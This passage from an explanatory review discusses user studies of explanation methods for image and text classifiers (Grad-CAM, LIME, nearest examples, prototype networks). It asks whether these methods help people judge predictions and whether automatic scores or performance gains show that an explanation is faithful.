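Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a task closer to actual use. They showed 320 people an image, a ResNet-34's label for it and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region that maximises the class score. Others saw a heat map from a separate network that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose representations in the classifier were most similar to that of the image shown.

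For each dataset, the test images consisted of 150 that the classifier got right, 150 that it got wrong and 150 that the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. The table shows participants' average accuracy in per cent.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
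| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest images than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map, and the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly from each other. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the nearest images than with no explanation.

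The result for dog breeds changes if one leaves out the altered images and weights the rest by how often such cases occur in the dataset. People shown the nearest images then have the highest accuracy, 82.9%. The classifier alone, with a fixed confidence threshold deciding whether to accept its label, reaches 81.1%. People shown any of the three heat maps are still less accurate than the classifier alone.

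Part of this reversal may come from people's willingness to accept the label. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally made participants accept more labels, except for the prominent-object map, which made them reject more. Suppose people accept 60% of labels regardless of whether they are right, and a persuasive but uninformative picture raises this to 80%. Their accuracy changes as follows:

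| Share of labels that are correct | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 47% | 40% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| Four fifths | 56% | 68% |

The same useless picture appears harmful, neutral or helpful depending on the mix of right and wrong predictions. A study should therefore report how often people accept right predictions separately from how often they accept wrong ones. Using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, as Hase and Bansal did, also prevents this misleading result.

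Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. Nearest images also scored higher in the main experiment, but a group this small is weak evidence about experts in general.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested nearly 1,000 people using two tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues left out the class names so that people could not rely on their own knowledge. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time,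 compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The experiments covered heat maps from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are small patches from training images. Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations heavily to make them usable. One network arranged its prototypes in a tree with 511 decision points, and participants made only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying some methods makes comparisons unfair, because complexity partly determines whether an explanation is useful. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the tests hid the strength of each match and sorted the prototypes by class, unlike many of the networks they were meant to represent. The prototype results are therefore hard to generalise, but the criticism about prototypes does not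 apply to the heat maps.

Participants nevertheless preferred a model with explanations and would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. That preference could lead them to choose a less accurate model even if its explanations do not help them catch errors.

### Automatic scores and users' performance

Researchers could save the expense of user studies if deletion or overlap scores predicted how well people perform. Nguyen and colleagues tested three measures of how much a heat map overlaps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between an image's overlap score and people's accuracy on it were 0.15 to 0.22. For Grad-CAM on the dog dataset and for extremal perturbation on either dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged labels correctly even when the heat map missed the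 object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

These tests measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. Colin and colleagues report that the faithfulness measures they tried did not predict usefulness either. Measures of how complex a heat map is, or how hard it is to tell what it highlights, better predicted where heat maps would fail to help.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, performance and automatic scores for the same three methods. They analysed data from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw heat maps from one method. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three images of one class with heat maps. They then estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet50 classified correctly and predicted whether it would classify six further images correctly.

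| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion AUC (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion AUC (high is good) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than LIME or guided backpropagation users did. They also made fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, though all three groups predicted only slightly better than guessing. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion. Which method looks best therefore depends on whether it is judged by users' performance or by deletion area.

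Grad-CAM's lead may be partly due to how the maps were displayed. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph in LIME's maps was faint and guided backpropagation's maps had none behind them, though all participants saw the original photographs above the maps. Every group had heat maps, so the experiment can rank the three methods but cannot show that any of them helped.

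Kares and colleagues also tested whether, within each group, people's estimates were more accurate for classes with better automatic scores. Better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but not for Grad-CAM. A deletion area lower by 0.05 went with estimates about two points more accurate for guided backpropagation and about one point more accurate for LIME. Better insertion scores went with less accurate estimates for LIME and had no significant association with accuracy for the other two methods. The study used only 12 classes, and its statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If people found some classes easier for unrelated reasons, that could appear as an effect of the heat maps.

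One of the puzzling results may come from a mislabeled measure. Kares and colleagues treat low entropy and low "sparseness" as signs of a concise map, but the two measures rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. This suggests that high sparseness means a concise map, as with the Gini index. If so, more concise maps went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, although the paper concludes the opposite.

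Kares and colleagues suggest guided backpropagation for regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The method's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which is a strong reason for caution.

### What each task requires

Comparisons such as "Grad-CAM beats LIME" do not show why one method helped more. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, instead constructed explanations with chosen properties. They wrote simple functions to serve as the model, so they knew how it worked. Some attributions were as faithful as possible. Others were as faithful as possible while also being sparse (having few non-zero values), robust (changing little between similar inputs), or both.

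The tasks were forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and checking whether the model had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a lending system. Nofshin and colleagues first ran the experiment with simulated users. Each was a decision tree that learned from ten examples. They limited its depth to two because people would struggle to learn more complicated rules in one session. A second version could use only the two largest attributions, to imitate a person under time pressure.

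Faithful attributions did best for finding the forbidden feature, because a sparse explanation may assign zero to a feature with a small influence. Less obviously, robust attributions did best in counterfactual simulation. For example, the model $f(x) = x + \tfrac12\sin(10x)$ rises overall but has small waves. At $x = \pi/10$ its slope is −4, so a reader given this faithful local slope would expect a larger $x$ to lower the output. Yet increasing $x$ by $\pi/10$ raises the output by 0.31. A reader given only the general trend, a slope of 1, would correctly expect a rise. The local slope is accurate for tiny changes, but the user wants to predict the effect of a larger one.

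To validate the simulations, Nofshin and colleagues tested people on four of the 18 simulated conditions. They presented the model as a problem about the health of aliens so that prior knowledge would not help. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension questions, about ten for each combination of task and explanation. Seven of the 17 differences found with simulated users were significant for people, and none was in the opposite direction. Faithful attributions were clearly best for the forbidden feature, but none of the five differences expected under time pressure was significant.

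Among the higher-scoring half of participants in each condition, 13 of the 17 differences held. This support is weaker than it appears because the researchers selected these participants by the same scores they then compared. They also chose many of the test questions because simulated users had answered them correctly only when given the explanation expected to be best. The validation shows that the simulations can identify explanations worth testing on people, but not how much those explanations would help with ordinary questions.

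People did better than the decision trees that simulated them at finding the forbidden feature, because they checked whether its attribution was exactly zero, while the trees had learned a threshold that was too high. A simulation can therefore be worse than people at one task and better at another.

Nofshin and colleagues consider language models as possible substitutes for people but advise caution, because a model may retain and apply complex explanations that people would not. A model could also match people's average accuracy while getting different questions right. A sound validation would compare the model's answers with people's question by question and include explanations that people are known to misuse.

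### What a null result can mean

An explanation that does not improve people's performance may be unfaithful, faithful but hard to read, or irrelevant to the task. One question from Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. The classifier called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants had seen explanations.

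LIME gave all its chosen words very small weights, so readers had no reason to expect the prediction to change. The weights may still have been faithful, because LIME estimates the effect of removing words, and the new word "devoid" may have changed the prediction. Anchors identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive prediction, which may have been true but was irrelevant once the word was gone. The prototype network showed another film review without marking any important words, so readers could not tell which similarities mattered.

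Heat maps can be irrelevant to error checking. Nguyen and colleagues observed that they often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. When a classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, a heat map highlighting the bird may be perfectly faithful, but the user can't see from it that lorikeets have different plumage, as they could from photographs of lorikeets.

Even a relevant and faithful explanation can fail if people misread it. Schuff and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between finding the causes of an event and communicating them, and either step can go wrong. In Nofshin and colleagues' forbidden-feature task, four participants checked whether the feature's attribution was the smallest, when they should have checked whether it was zero. Others ignored the explanations and looked for patterns in the examples.

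If explanations don't help people in a study, researchers can add conditions to narrow down the cause. They can use a model whose rule is known, which lets them include an explanation that is certain to be faithful. If that explanation doesn't help people either, the problem lies in its presentation, its relevance or the test. Researchers can then give the same test to a simple learning program. If the program improves with the explanations and people don't, the explanations contain useful information that people aren't using. If neither improves, the explanations probably lack the information the task requires.

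The test may also be too weak to detect a benefit. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Letting participants consult the examples, or using a larger sample, might reveal one.

### Why a gain does not prove faithfulness

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw heat maps for ordinary ImageNet photographs were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone. That range includes people who saw a map of the most prominent object, which came from a different network and could be faithful to the classifier only by coincidence. Showing people only the classifier's label and confidence accounted for 4 of those points. Any further gain from the maps therefore did not require information about the classifier's reasoning.

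In Nofshin and colleagues' counterfactual task, robust attributions improved performance, but apparently not by giving participants information about the model. Many participants shown these attributions did well by working out the model's behaviour from the examples alone. The researchers suggest that the attributions were easy to ignore because they never changed, which left people free to attend to the inputs.

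Hiding the explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, rules out explanations that only give away the answer, but people can still learn a useful rule from a false explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" whenever it contains snow, and a heat map wrongly highlights the grey sky. If snow and grey sky always occur together, people who learn "grey sky means wolf" will predict every output correctly. Photographs of snow under a blue sky would expose the error, since the classifier would still label them "wolf" and the participants would not. A gain in prediction accuracy is therefore much better evidence of faithfulness when the test includes inputs that separate the highlighted feature from everything that normally accompanies it.
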